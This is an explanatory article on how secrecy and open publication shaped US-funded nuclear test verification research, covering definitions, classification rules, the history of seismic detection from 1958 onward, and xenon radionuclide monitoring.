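# Open publication and classification in government-funded verification research

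## What do verification, national technical means and classification mean?

Verification research is scientific and engineering research on how one state can check that another is keeping an arms agreement. It includes telling an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, finding traces of a bomb test in the air, and counting missile silos from orbit. Governments pay for most of it. In the United States, universities did some of the work and published it in ordinary journals. Other work required security clearances, and only approved officials and contractors could read the results. In 2026 a similar split appeared in the US government's testing of AI models. Whether secrecy damaged the science, or the public's trust in it, depends a good deal on which part of the work was secret, and the official terms help to distinguish the parts.

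### Verification and monitoring

The standard American definition of verification dates from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the US–Soviet negotiations on nuclear missiles that began in 1969. In March 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defined it as "assessing compliance with the provisions contained in arms control treaties and agreements". The wording appears in *Breakout*, a secret study that William Harris wrote for the agency at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US government.

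Monitoring is narrower than verification and means collecting the measurements on which verification rests. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress, divides the process into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. For example, the language of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, allowed each side no more than 100 interceptor launchers in any one deployment area. In monitoring, a satellite photographs the area. In analysis, specialists compare the pictures with other sources to arrive at a count. Officials then evaluate whether the count, with its uncertainties, fits the treaty. If it does not, they decide whether to complain, build up their own forces or leave the treaty. The Congressional Research Service treats the judgement about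 compliance as essentially political. American practice also separates monitoring from verification. When a treaty goes to the Senate, the State Department assesses whether the country can verify it, and the intelligence agencies assess how well they can monitor it.

Verification can fail even when monitoring is good. American negotiators thought the first SALT agreements had stopped the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) recounts that Soviet engineers then fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into slightly enlarged silos built for the SS-11. Perry's *The Faces of Verification* (1977) reprints an exchange from a 1975 hearing in which Senator Henry Jackson called Soviet missile changes a clear violation. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger answered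 that the most one could allege was "violation of our interpretation of our unilateral statement", and he doubted that an American statement bound the Soviets at all. A citizen with no clearance could follow that dispute because it was about the wording of published agreements.

Other disputes did depend on the sensors. The Senate committee judged that the United States could monitor most of the numerical limits in the second SALT treaty with high or high-moderate confidence, and most of the limits on the quality of weapons with high to moderate confidence, but some provisions with only low confidence. The full reasoning stayed in a classified report, which the committee urged senators to read. There is "no such thing as a 100-percent verifiable agreement", according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

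### National technical means

National technical means are a state's own sensors for watching other states, such as photographic satellites, radars, electronic listening posts and seismic stations. States usually run them in secret and do not need permission from the countries they observe. The United States and Russia would operate them even without a treaty, because the sensors also supply ordinary military intelligence. On-site inspections, by contrast, need the inspected country's permission and would not take place without a treaty.

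Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) gave the use of these sensors a legal basis. Each party was to check compliance using the national technical means "at its disposal", in a manner consistent with international law. Each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment that would impede verification, although existing construction and overhaul practices could continue. The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise doubts about compliance and discuss unintended interference with sensors.

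The treaty did not define the term. In *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass found no definition in the later agreements either, although their drafters had defined far more trivial items in great detail. Krass argues that both sides preferred vagueness. The Americans did not want to list sensitive systems, and any system left off a list might lose its protection. American negotiators also believed that the Soviets would not accept the legitimacy of US listening stations in third countries. Krass points out that none of these treaties mentions satellites by name. US officials kept silent about photographing Soviet territory from orbit until President Carter acknowledged it in 1978.

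Harris argued that the treaty clauses protecting national technical means covered a sensor only while it checked the terms of that particular treaty. A satellite that also gathered targets for a nuclear strike, or watched a regional war, might fall outside them, and the Soviet Union had long distinguished lawful observation from espionage. Harris also thought that the law protected the monitoring of things that were easiest to see, such as the number of launchers, but not of some things that mattered more to the strategic balance, such as the accuracy of warheads. This was a pessimistic reading in a preliminary draft. Krass, in a later public work, thought governments were very unlikely to attack satellites in peacetime, whatever legal reservations they kept.

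### How classification works

Classification is the legal restriction of information to people whom the government has approved to see it. The American rules come from Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, described it in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, governs information on the design of nuclear weapons.

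Under the order, an authorised official may classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, and scientific matters relating to national security. The government must also own the information, control it or have had it produced. The order therefore does not cover a seismologist's analysis done with a university's instruments and no government money, but it can cover the same analysis done for an intelligence agency. Officials may not classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security", or use classification to hide an error or spare an agency embarrassment. They may classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts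 do not.

Information is classified as Confidential if its release could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave" damage. To read any of it, a person needs a security clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know that particular information. The need-to-know requirement can also keep information from policymakers who use it. The Senate committee found that during the first SALT agreements, some intelligence on possible Soviet violations had for a time not reached executive officials who needed it.

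A compartment further restricts access to one subject, whatever the classification level. The order's general term is "special access program". Senior officials may create one only where the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules of access are not enough, and the number of people admitted should be reasonably small. The pages of Harris's study, for example, carry markings such as BYEMAN and TALENT-KEYHOLE, which were control systems for satellite intelligence, and HEXAGON, GAMBIT and KENNEN, which were satellite programmes. Readers had to send comments to RAND through the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs the satellites. According to the preface, RAND did not carry out its usual peer review "owing to the nature of the material".

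Robert Perry worked at the same institute as Harris, on much the same question at about the same time, but his work was not restricted by codewords. Perry thanked several RAND colleagues for reading earlier drafts and presented the paper at a conference near London in May 1977. RAND published it. Because the paper was public, Perry could discuss the sensors' capabilities only in general terms. Harris could name the satellites, but hardly anyone could correct him.

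Even after leaving their jobs, many people who signed nondisclosure agreements must submit their writing to the agency before they publish it, a procedure called prepublication review. For those admitted to intelligence compartments, this duty normally lasts for life. The executive order provides ways to contest classification, including appeal to an interagency panel, but these don't cover manuscripts under prepublication review. A former official who thinks an agency has cut too much has to argue with that agency or go to court.

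Classification is meant to be temporary, so the official who classifies a document sets a date or event for its release. The default is ten years, and the ordinary maximum is twenty-five. Records of permanent historical value become public automatically after twenty-five years unless the agency obtains an exemption, for instance because release would impair an intelligence method still in use. Exempt records can stay closed for fifty years, and in rarer cases for seventy-five or longer. Members of the public can ask for an earlier review and appeal a refusal to the interagency panel. But they must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard if they have never seen it, and the agency may decline to say whether it exists. Harris's draft, which dates from about 1976, reached the public in June 2025.

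### Who does what

Five bodies recur in the history of verification research.

| Body | Task | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA, later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Pays outside scientists, as in VELA Uniform, its programme on detecting underground nuclear tests by seismology | Largely anyone, in the case of university seismology |
| AFTAC, the Air Force Technical Applications Center | Runs the US Atomic Energy Detection System, which looks for foreign nuclear explosions | Mainly cleared officials |
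| National Reconnaissance Office | Builds and operates US reconnaissance satellites | Cleared people admitted to its compartments |
| National laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Sandia | Develop nuclear weapons, build detection sensors and analyse their data | Depends on the report: some are unclassified, many are secret |
| The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's organisation, in Vienna | Runs the International Monitoring System, a worldwide sensor network | All states that have signed the treaty |

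Secrecy covered some seismic monitoring as well as satellites. AFTAC ran secret seismic and radionuclide networks (the latter look for radioactive debris and gases) alongside open academic research. In 1949 its predecessor detected the first Soviet atomic test from radioactive material in the air, but only cleared people with a need to know knew who had detected it. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, the Air Force did not admit until 1975 that AFTAC ran the detection system. By then American universities had been publishing government-funded research on the seismology of nuclear tests for more than a decade.

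The secret network was large, and it still operates. AFTAC has more than 3,600 sensors worldwide, according to the 16th Air Force's *Unit Fact Sheets*. One detachment, at Alice Springs in Australia, looks after 22 seismic detectors, and many of the network's seismometers are designs from the 1950s and 1960s (Air Force Times, *Patrick AFB's secret lab watches for nuclear explosions worldwide*, 2019). The stations that the United States contributes to the International Monitoring System are separate. David O'Brien, AFTAC's chief scientist, told Pellerin in a 2011 interview (*Sensor network detects nuclear blasts worldwide*) that the Pentagon supplies seismic, infrasound (very low-pitched sound) and radionuclide stations to the treaty's network, and that the United States, as a signatory, receives all of the network's data. American analysts can therefore read the shared data alongside their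 own, while most other people have access to the shared data at most.

Not everything about satellites was secret. The Vela satellites, which began as another branch of the ARPA project that included VELA Uniform, watched for the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. In 1979 one of them recorded such a flash over the southern oceans, and the government had several groups study it. That November, Los Alamos wrote an unclassified report on the light from nuclear explosions, while most of the other studies listed in the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006) were Secret. Secrecy depended more on the document than on the scientific field. A university scientist could publish a method for recognising an explosion, and AFTAC could apply it to records that the scientist would never see.

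### Size, independence and credibility

Claims that secrecy harms a field of research often combine effects that need separate evidence. Here, a field's size means the number of people who can publish on the subject, teach it and be hired from outside. Cleared staff do not count towards it. AFTAC needs a substantial workforce to keep thousands of sensors running, but a technician who may not describe the work cannot train a student in it, and an outside employer cannot judge the work from published papers. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *AFTAC* reports finding just one book about the organisation, which had by then been at work for some six decades.

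Researchers are independent if they can contradict the agency that funds them and keep their contracts, data and posts. The evidence for independence is a record of people who have done so. Classification gives the agency more power over researchers, because withdrawing a clearance also cuts off access to the data. Insiders can still disagree openly within secret work. Analysts at the national laboratories and the Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, wrote reports rejecting a presidential panel's view that the 1979 flash was probably not a nuclear test. But the government decided who could read the reports, and many became public only through Freedom of Information Act requests.

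Credibility is acceptance by allies, rivals and other outsiders, and it can differ sharply from one audience to another. An ally may receive a secret briefing. A rival accused of cheating usually knows the truth already and can deny it in public with little risk if the evidence stays secret. Everyone else has only what the government publishes, so they may reject a correct finding or accept a wrong one. Perry noted that the United States would have to disclose what it knew about a violation to get it stopped, and that doing so could expose the sensor that detected it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had publicly asked in 1976 whether disclosure was always worth that risk.

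## How open was the seismic research that governments paid for?

American universities published most of their government-funded work on detecting underground nuclear tests. The government kept secret the records from AFTAC's stations, the yields of most US explosions and, until December 1993, the existence of 204 of those explosions. Seismologists could check each other's reasoning but often could not test it against a known explosion.

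### The Geneva conference

Test detection hardly existed as an academic subject before 1958. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test ban treaty), Richards and Zavales (1996) describe the seismology of that time as a science practised at a few tens of institutions worldwide. Its paper records rarely left the buildings where they were kept. Pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. There had been only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957.

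The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US weapons programme, announced that no instrument more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away had detected Rainier's seismic signal. Scientists who knew this figure was too low objected, and the commission raised it to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales also doubt the second figure, because the Alaskan instrument recorded many signals of about the same size that day.

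President Eisenhower wanted experts to agree on a monitoring system before any political talks on a test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resisted at first but then accepted. Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 for the Conference of Experts. For underground tests they relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, which travels through the deep Earth much as a pulse of sound travels through air. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations. The method works only if enough stations can detect that first movement above the background noise.

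The number of stations needed depended on the smallest explosion that the governments wanted to identify. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion would take some 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, and expected them to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. All of these estimates relied on data from the Rainier test. The conference recommended a system similar to Penney's.

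### Hardtack II

In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests in Nevada, which included several underground explosions. AFOAT-1, as AFTAC was then called, convened a group of seismologists to review the records. The signals were about 60 per cent as strong as expected from Rainier, and the first movement was harder to read. The group concluded that the conference's statements about five-kiloton events applied better to events of about 20 kilotons.

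Officials met on 30 December to decide what to do with the data. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, some reporters already had the story. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, wanted the Soviet delegation to have the data before the American public did. Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, noted that the public took the Geneva report as authoritative. The group agreed to publish the results "as facts without setting forth any particular conclusions". On 5 January 1959 the White House released a statement, and the chief US negotiator informed his Soviet counterpart. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists soon reported that people were questioning the timing and method of the release, since test ban talks were in progress. The suspicion was natural, but if officials had withheld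 the data, the public would have kept relying on figures that the government privately thought were wrong.

Soviet and American scientists argued over the seismic records in Geneva at the end of 1959. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), by the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, draws on the transcripts. Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who presented the American analysis, fitted the formula M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a one-kiloton explosion, where log Y is zero, the Americans therefore expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the two sides differed widely on how many earthquakes a year were at least as large as a one-kiloton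 explosion. The American figure was about 25,000, and the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000.

Barth found that every scientist took his own government's side on these technical points, even though the US delegation included both Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, a physicist who wanted one. Barth found no instruction to the Americans to emphasise disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Both sides had the same measurements, but these came from so few explosions that they allowed either reading.

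Later data contradicted the pessimistic American estimates. Romney told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, the number was known to be approximately zero. Pentagon-funded research made some of the early corrections. By 1962, for example, it had cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40.

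The Americans also published a way to cheat on a test ban. Latter and colleagues had calculated that setting off an explosion in a large enough underground cavity would weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, an effect called decoupling. RAND issued their report in March 1959, Latter and Bethe explained the theory to the Soviet delegation, and a congressional committee reprinted the report in 1960. Soviet officials asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would work on ways to evade it. British and American experimenters then tested the theory with chemical explosives in cavities. Their results generally supported it, though the American results pointed to a factor smaller than 300.

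### The Berkner panel and VELA Uniform

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to restore the capability that the Geneva system seemed to have lost. Its members included Bethe, the academic seismologist Frank Press and Hugo Benioff, a seismologist who designed instruments at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Romney of AFOAT-1 also served on it, so the agency that ran the secret network helped plan the open research. In its first report, the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) judged that seismology had received weaker support than many other sciences. It also wanted new instruments for the world's existing seismic stations within a year, even if the United States had to supply them alone.

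The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959) contains the panel's main proposals. The panel wanted university, private and government laboratories to join a research programme with central direction, a single source of funds and review by a committee of scientists. It outlined about $18 million a year for seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. The panel's first report was classified Confidential and the memorandum Secret, but much of the research they led to was public.

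The Defense Department began the programme, called VELA, in September 1959 and funded it through ARPA, its research agency. In May 1960 Eisenhower approved an increase in VELA's budget from $10 million to $66 million, according to Time's *The Atom*. The seismic part was called VELA Uniform. ARPA divided some forty major contracts among several agents, each with its own technical area.

By Barth's account, which later accounts support, the Defense Department increased government funding for seismological research and development more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Spending on seismology before 1970 came to $202 million, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Over ten years that is about $20 million a year, up from $0.7 million before. But a large part of it paid for seismic arrays (groups of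 linked seismometers) and their operation. Until 1983 universities received around $6 million a year from ARPA, about nine times the old national total. ARPA's seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975 and was back up to $16 million in 1987.

### Who chose the questions?

Historians of Cold War science disagree about whether researchers used military money for their own ends or whether the money changed their research questions. Academic seismologists seem to have kept a good deal of freedom over their methods and results but had much less influence over which problems were funded.

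Some of the work was plainly basic science. Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory had an ARPA contract, managed by an Air Force laboratory, to see whether slower seismic waves could help identify explosions. Alsop's (1964) final report on the project, *Research Directed Toward the Use of Long and Intermediate Period Seismic Waves*, included the finding that large earthquakes in parts of the Pacific, the Arctic, the Indian Ocean and the African rift happened in much narrower zones than geologists had thought.

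The division between academics and military managers was also blurred, because some managers were seismologists. John DeNoyer, who managed VELA work at ARPA, had studied how to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and he favoured a test ban. He pushed for an experiment on decoupling and supported the Large Aperture Seismic Array, which began operating in 1965, according to the American Institute of Physics summary of an interview with him. Advisory groups of scientists had influence too. According to the U.S. State Department's record of a 1960 meeting, officials asked a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to consider what sizes of nuclear device the programme should explode.

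Arms control policy still had a large effect on which seismic waves researchers studied. After 1963 the United States monitored Soviet tests from outside Soviet territory, using waves that had travelled more than about 2,000 kilometres. Seismologists studied those distant signals intensively, especially after a 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons and the government wanted estimates of Soviet yields. Signals recorded within about 1,000 kilometres of an explosion are the strongest, but they became a priority again only when governments considered a complete test ban and monitoring stations inside the tested country. Research on them had remained permitted in the meantime, but governments had less reason to fund it.

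The World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network is the best example of shared data from the programme. The Berkner panel had recommended modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing stations, and the US Coast and Geodetic Survey installed them with VELA money from 1961. The network grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, all recording continuously in one format on photographic paper. Seismologists could compare records from different countries directly, and Richards and Zavales credit the network with important support for the theory of plate tectonics. But Lund Jacobsen found in *Seismograph diplomacy* (2020) that the United States did not tell participating countries the network's full surveillance purpose and presented the network as an advance in basic seismology. The Eastern Bloc, China, France and French-speaking African countries did not take part.

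### What the government published and what it withheld

The programme's existence and aims were public from the start. ARPA published its plans in *Project VELA Proceedings of Symposium, October 1960*, and a 1961 journal article, *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, described the programme to geophysicists. In *Vela Uniform as of Early 1963*, Bates and Pakiser (1963) told petroleum geologists what the work had revealed about the Earth's crust, seismic noise and instruments on the ocean floor. Even Romney, whose employer ran the secret network, published on the Hardtack II explosions in the Journal of Geophysical Research in 1959.

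| Subject | Open | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Journal articles, conference papers and many technical reports | How well AFTAC's own system performed |
| Seismic records | The standard network and university stations | AFTAC's stations |
| US explosions | Times and places of announced tests, and some yields | Most yields, and the existence of 204 tests until 1993 |
| Soviet explosions | Whatever seismologists could work out from their own records | Yields, which the Soviet government kept to itself |

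Unclassified reports were not always easy to get. The University of Michigan ran VESIAC, the programme's information centre, which compiled a *Bibliography of Seismology for Project VELA*. The bibliography's distribution notice offered copies to "qualified" requesters through the military's documentation centre. DARPA (1983), as ARPA was by then called, marked a report on its seismic data centre for unlimited public release.

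*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a formerly secret paper from the late 1950s, describes the US network of seismic, acoustic, electromagnetic and air-sampling stations around the Soviet Union. Together, the stations could detect and identify a test of ten kilotons or more at or near the surface with 90 to 100 per cent reliability. When the U.S. State Department published another report, from 1958, on the feasibility of a test ban, it still left out seven and a half lines on what the detection system could do.

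### Why missing ground truth mattered

Ground truth is independent information about an event, such as the time, place, depth and yield of an explosion. Seismologists need it because explosions of the same size produce different signals in different places. Hard rock transmits more of an explosion's energy as seismic waves than loose sediment does, and the Earth's upper layers weaken those waves more in some regions than in others.

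Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in a New Mexico salt bed in December 1961, showed how far off seismic estimates could be. Experiments with chemical explosives had led people to expect a weak signal from salt, but the signal was significantly larger than that of a five-kiloton test in Nevada. A Soviet proposal would have opened 200 square kilometres around the estimated location to inspection, and the true site lay outside that area. Seismologists estimated the depth at about 130 kilometres, which implied an earthquake because no one can drill that deep. The true depth was about 350 metres. The errors were visible only because the true time and place were known.

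Yields were harder to estimate. In 1959 Romney's figures made magnitude 4.75 equivalent to about 19 kilotons. A 1981 formula for a typical rock at the Nevada Test Site, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, gives about 10 kilotons for the same magnitude. For the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, seismologists reported m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y in 1992, which gives only 2.5. Applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet explosion of that magnitude would therefore have overestimated its yield about fourfold. Errors of this kind lay behind the later dispute over Soviet yields. University seismologists had too few known yields to work from at either site, because the Soviet government published none and the American government changed its policy several times on announcing its own.

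The Soviet side offered one useful comparison early on. In March 1960 its engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in a chamber in Kirgizia and reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from five kilotons under Rainier's conditions. Latter would not accept the statement because the Soviets "have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales think the claim was about right. It was an early hint that the relation between magnitude and yield varied by region, but Western experts could not use it because they could not check it.

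### Unannounced American tests

On 7 December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the United States had never announced. In the speech, *Openness* (1993), she said that they made up about 20 per cent of all US tests and that the government had kept them secret to stop the Russians from knowing about and monitoring them. Robert Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that tracked nuclear weapons, had suspected another motive, telling the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1988 that the government wanted to make its testing look less active than it was.

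Outsiders had already found more than half of the secret U.S. tests before the government disclosed them. In *Behind the disclosure of U.S. secret tests*, Norris, Cochran and Arkin described how Riley Geary, a seismologist at Caltech, searched the institute's records from stations about 200 kilometres from the test site. Geary looked for small events within the known testing areas, between 6 a.m. and 4 p.m., that began exactly on the minute and often on the hour or half-hour. The shape of the waves and the later signal of the underground cavity collapsing also helped. Norris's group had found many earlier cases in a monthly journal of seismic activity from the US Geological Survey, a government agency.

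In 1988 the group counted 137 secret tests. Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, put the number at 111 of the 204. Their figure may be lower because the Energy Department occasionally declassified a test in the intervening years. The other 93 tests had escaped notice, and O'Leary said the total shocked people who followed the subject closely.

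This secrecy probably kept little from Soviet analysts, who could read the Geological Survey's journal as easily as Norris could, but it hindered American research. The unannounced tests were mostly very small, some well under a kiloton, and explosions of that size are the hardest to tell from earthquakes. In a public catalogue, an unlabelled explosion looks like a small earthquake. If the government had published the times and places of these tests, researchers would have had dozens more known explosions to study.

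### Peer review and military relevance in the 1990s

By the late 1980s ARPA was spending more of its seismic budget on arrays and computer centres, and universities were getting less. In 1990 Congress took money from ARPA to set up a university programme under the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. It ran from 1991 to 1996. Any group could propose work on a broad list of problems, and other scientists reviewed the proposals. AFTAC and ARPA then judged how relevant each one was to monitoring, and the office weighed both opinions. From 1993 to 1996 it awarded $3.3 million a year, in 57 grants and contracts.

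This arrangement was fairly open, and university involvement recovered somewhat, but many leading seismologists chose not to take part. The National Research Council mentions this alongside the programme's unstable funding and yearly budget troubles, and does not blame secrecy or the relevance review. Unstable funding gave researchers who had to support doctoral students for several years good reason to look elsewhere.

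The relevance review may have influenced the choice of topics, however. The programme gave high priority to identifying and locating events, and low priority to detecting them and to studying how signals differ between regions. The Council's own panel reviewed the same field in *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the final chapter of the National Academies' 1997 report, and gave high priority to both of the programme's low-priority subjects. The panel did not object to peer reviewers who understood the military programme, but it wanted basic research protected from short-term operational needs, and thought that open access to the International Monitoring System's data would help. It also asked for publication of basic information on American infrasound monitoring in the 1950s and 1960s, so that researchers could learn how strong a signal to expect from an explosion of a given size. By the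 time of the report, the United States had only a few infrasound experts left.

The Pentagon closed the Air Force programme in 1996 and put its research on test monitoring under a new office. For 1997 that office had $29.1 million, of which $8.8 million was for peer-reviewed outside research and the rest for building data systems. Responsibility was meanwhile moving to the Department of Energy. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* (Jih, 2024), a talk by a State Department official, dates the transfer to 1994. The understanding was that the national laboratories would run the work and universities and companies could still compete for funds. But the department's spending on outside research fell from about $4 million a year in 1995 and 1996 to about $0.4 million in 1997, when its budget for test ban research was $69.6 million.

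## How open is radionuclide monitoring research?

Scientists publish freely on how to detect the radioactive traces of a nuclear test, but the readings are harder to get. The test-ban treaty organisation's monitoring network sends them to governments, and outside researchers generally need a contract for access. These researchers have reason to want the readings because seismic records can show that something exploded underground, but not that it was nuclear.

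### How a test leaves traces in the air

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium into hundreds of kinds of radioactive atoms, called fission products. In an underground explosion, the heat vaporises them and the nearby rock. As the cavity cools, most of them condense and stay in the melted rock. Xenon stays a gas and hardly reacts with anything, so it can get out. Some may escape within seconds, for example along the cables that run from the device to the tunnel entrance. More may escape when crews reopen the tunnel or drill for samples. The rest can seep through cracks for months, mostly when the air pressure above ground drops.

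The wind then carries and dilutes the gas. If each cubic metre of air at a distant station holds a thousand-trillionth of the original release, a leak of a trillion becquerels arrives as one millibecquerel per cubic metre. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) Lars-Erik De Geer of the Swedish Defence Research Agency describes the sampling in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012). A Swedish-designed machine, SAUNA, draws in about a cubic metre of air an hour for 12 hours and traps the xenon on charcoal. Seven hours of processing leave about one cubic centimetre of xenon, and a detector counts its decays for 11 hours. The machine can detect as little as about 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre of most xenon isotopes. The limit for xenon-135 is about 0.9, because much of it decays during processing.

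Other stations collect dust instead of gas. They draw air through a filter for a day, wait a day, and then measure the filter's gamma rays for another day. The test ban treaty provides for 80 of these stations, half of them also equipped to detect xenon.

### Telling a bomb from a reactor

Power reactors and the plants that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so detecting it is only weak evidence of a nuclear explosion. Stations therefore compare four forms of the gas: xenon-135, with a half-life of 9.14 hours, xenon-133m (2.2 days), xenon-133 (5.2 days) and xenon-131m (11.8 days). The "m" marks an excited state of the nucleus. An explosion makes its fission products all at once, so the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 starts high. In a reactor that runs for weeks, xenon-135 soon levels off while xenon-133 keeps accumulating, so the ratio is low.

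The ratio also falls with time, because xenon-135 decays faster. Its half-life, T, follows from the two separate half-lives in hours:

1/T = 1/9.14 − 1/125.8, so T ≈ 9.9 hours

Over five days, the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 halves about 12.2 times, so it falls roughly 4,600-fold. Xenon-135 falls about 9,000-fold in that time, while xenon-133 falls by slightly less than half.

The table applies that factor to starting ratios from De Geer's article and from *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010* (2013) by Christopher Wright, a physicist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra.

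| Source of the xenon | Xenon-135 to xenon-133 at the source | Five days later |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 explosion, if the xenon separates at once from other fission products | about 1,640 | 0.35 |
| Power reactor soon after start-up | up to about 70 | 0.015 |
| Power reactor in steady operation | 0.25 to 0.5 | about 0.0001 or less |
| Medical-isotope plant, shortly after irradiation | below 2 to 3 | below 0.0007 |

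After five days the bomb's xenon has the same ratio as fresh gas from an ordinary reactor. The first row is also an extreme case. Radioactive iodine decays into xenon, and if the two stay together after an explosion, Wright calculates a ratio of only about 1.4 after two days. A high ratio is therefore strong evidence of a very recent event, but a low one may mean that the sample is old. Delay is a problem for the network. In 1997 the National Academies panel thought detecting a possible explosion could take ten days to two weeks.

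Comparing several isotopes helps, but medical-isotope plants complicate that too. According to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017), they irradiate small uranium samples for only three or four days and process them within 24 hours, so many of the xenon isotopes do not have time to reach their long-term proportions. The resulting isotope ratios can be indistinguishable from those of an explosion, according to *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020). That paper examines a possible additional tracer, argon-37, which neutrons from an underground explosion produce in the surrounding rock. Nobody routinely monitors commercial reactors' argon-37 emissions, so the study had to calculate them.

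### The Bravo fallout and secret air sampling

Civilian scientists showed in the 1950s how much they could learn from fallout. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Bravo, a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, and its crew of 23, who carried it back to Japan. The American government could not control who studied it there. Chemists in Tokyo under Kenjiro Kimura analysed the ash and published their results. They found uranium-237 along with fission products.

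Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, learned of the Japanese measurements from Yasushi Nishiwaki, a scientist from Osaka. Uranium-237 forms when a very fast neutron knocks another neutron out of ordinary uranium-238, and fusion produces neutrons fast enough to do this. Rotblat inferred that the bomb had three stages. A fission explosion set off fusion, and the fusion neutrons then split a large mass of ordinary uranium around the fusion fuel. That last stage supplied most of the energy and fallout. Rotblat published the argument in 1955, and he was right about the design, which was among the most closely held secrets in the United States.

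The US Air Force was doing similar chemistry in secret. One of its weather aircraft, flying between Japan and Alaska, had collected the debris that revealed the first Soviet test in 1949. AFTAC and its predecessors went on sampling the air, and their analysts could compare debris from many tests over many years, while academic chemists had only the fallout that landed near them.

Some government laboratories did publish their findings. In December 1966 a Swedish air-sampling network picked up debris unusually rich in barium-140 from an underground Soviet test. A Swedish scientist described the debris in the journal *Health Physics* in 1968. The barium came from xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of 13.6 seconds, so the gas must have escaped almost immediately after the explosion. De Geer relied on the same barium-140 signature more than forty years later.

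### Who can see the monitoring data?

Much of the science is now public. The designers of SAUNA published how it works, and other researchers have published the xenon levels that stations normally record, which analysts need to tell whether a new reading is unusual. At Takasaki in Japan, for example, 1,088 samples from 2007 and 2008 averaged 0.22 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre, with a maximum of 4.77.

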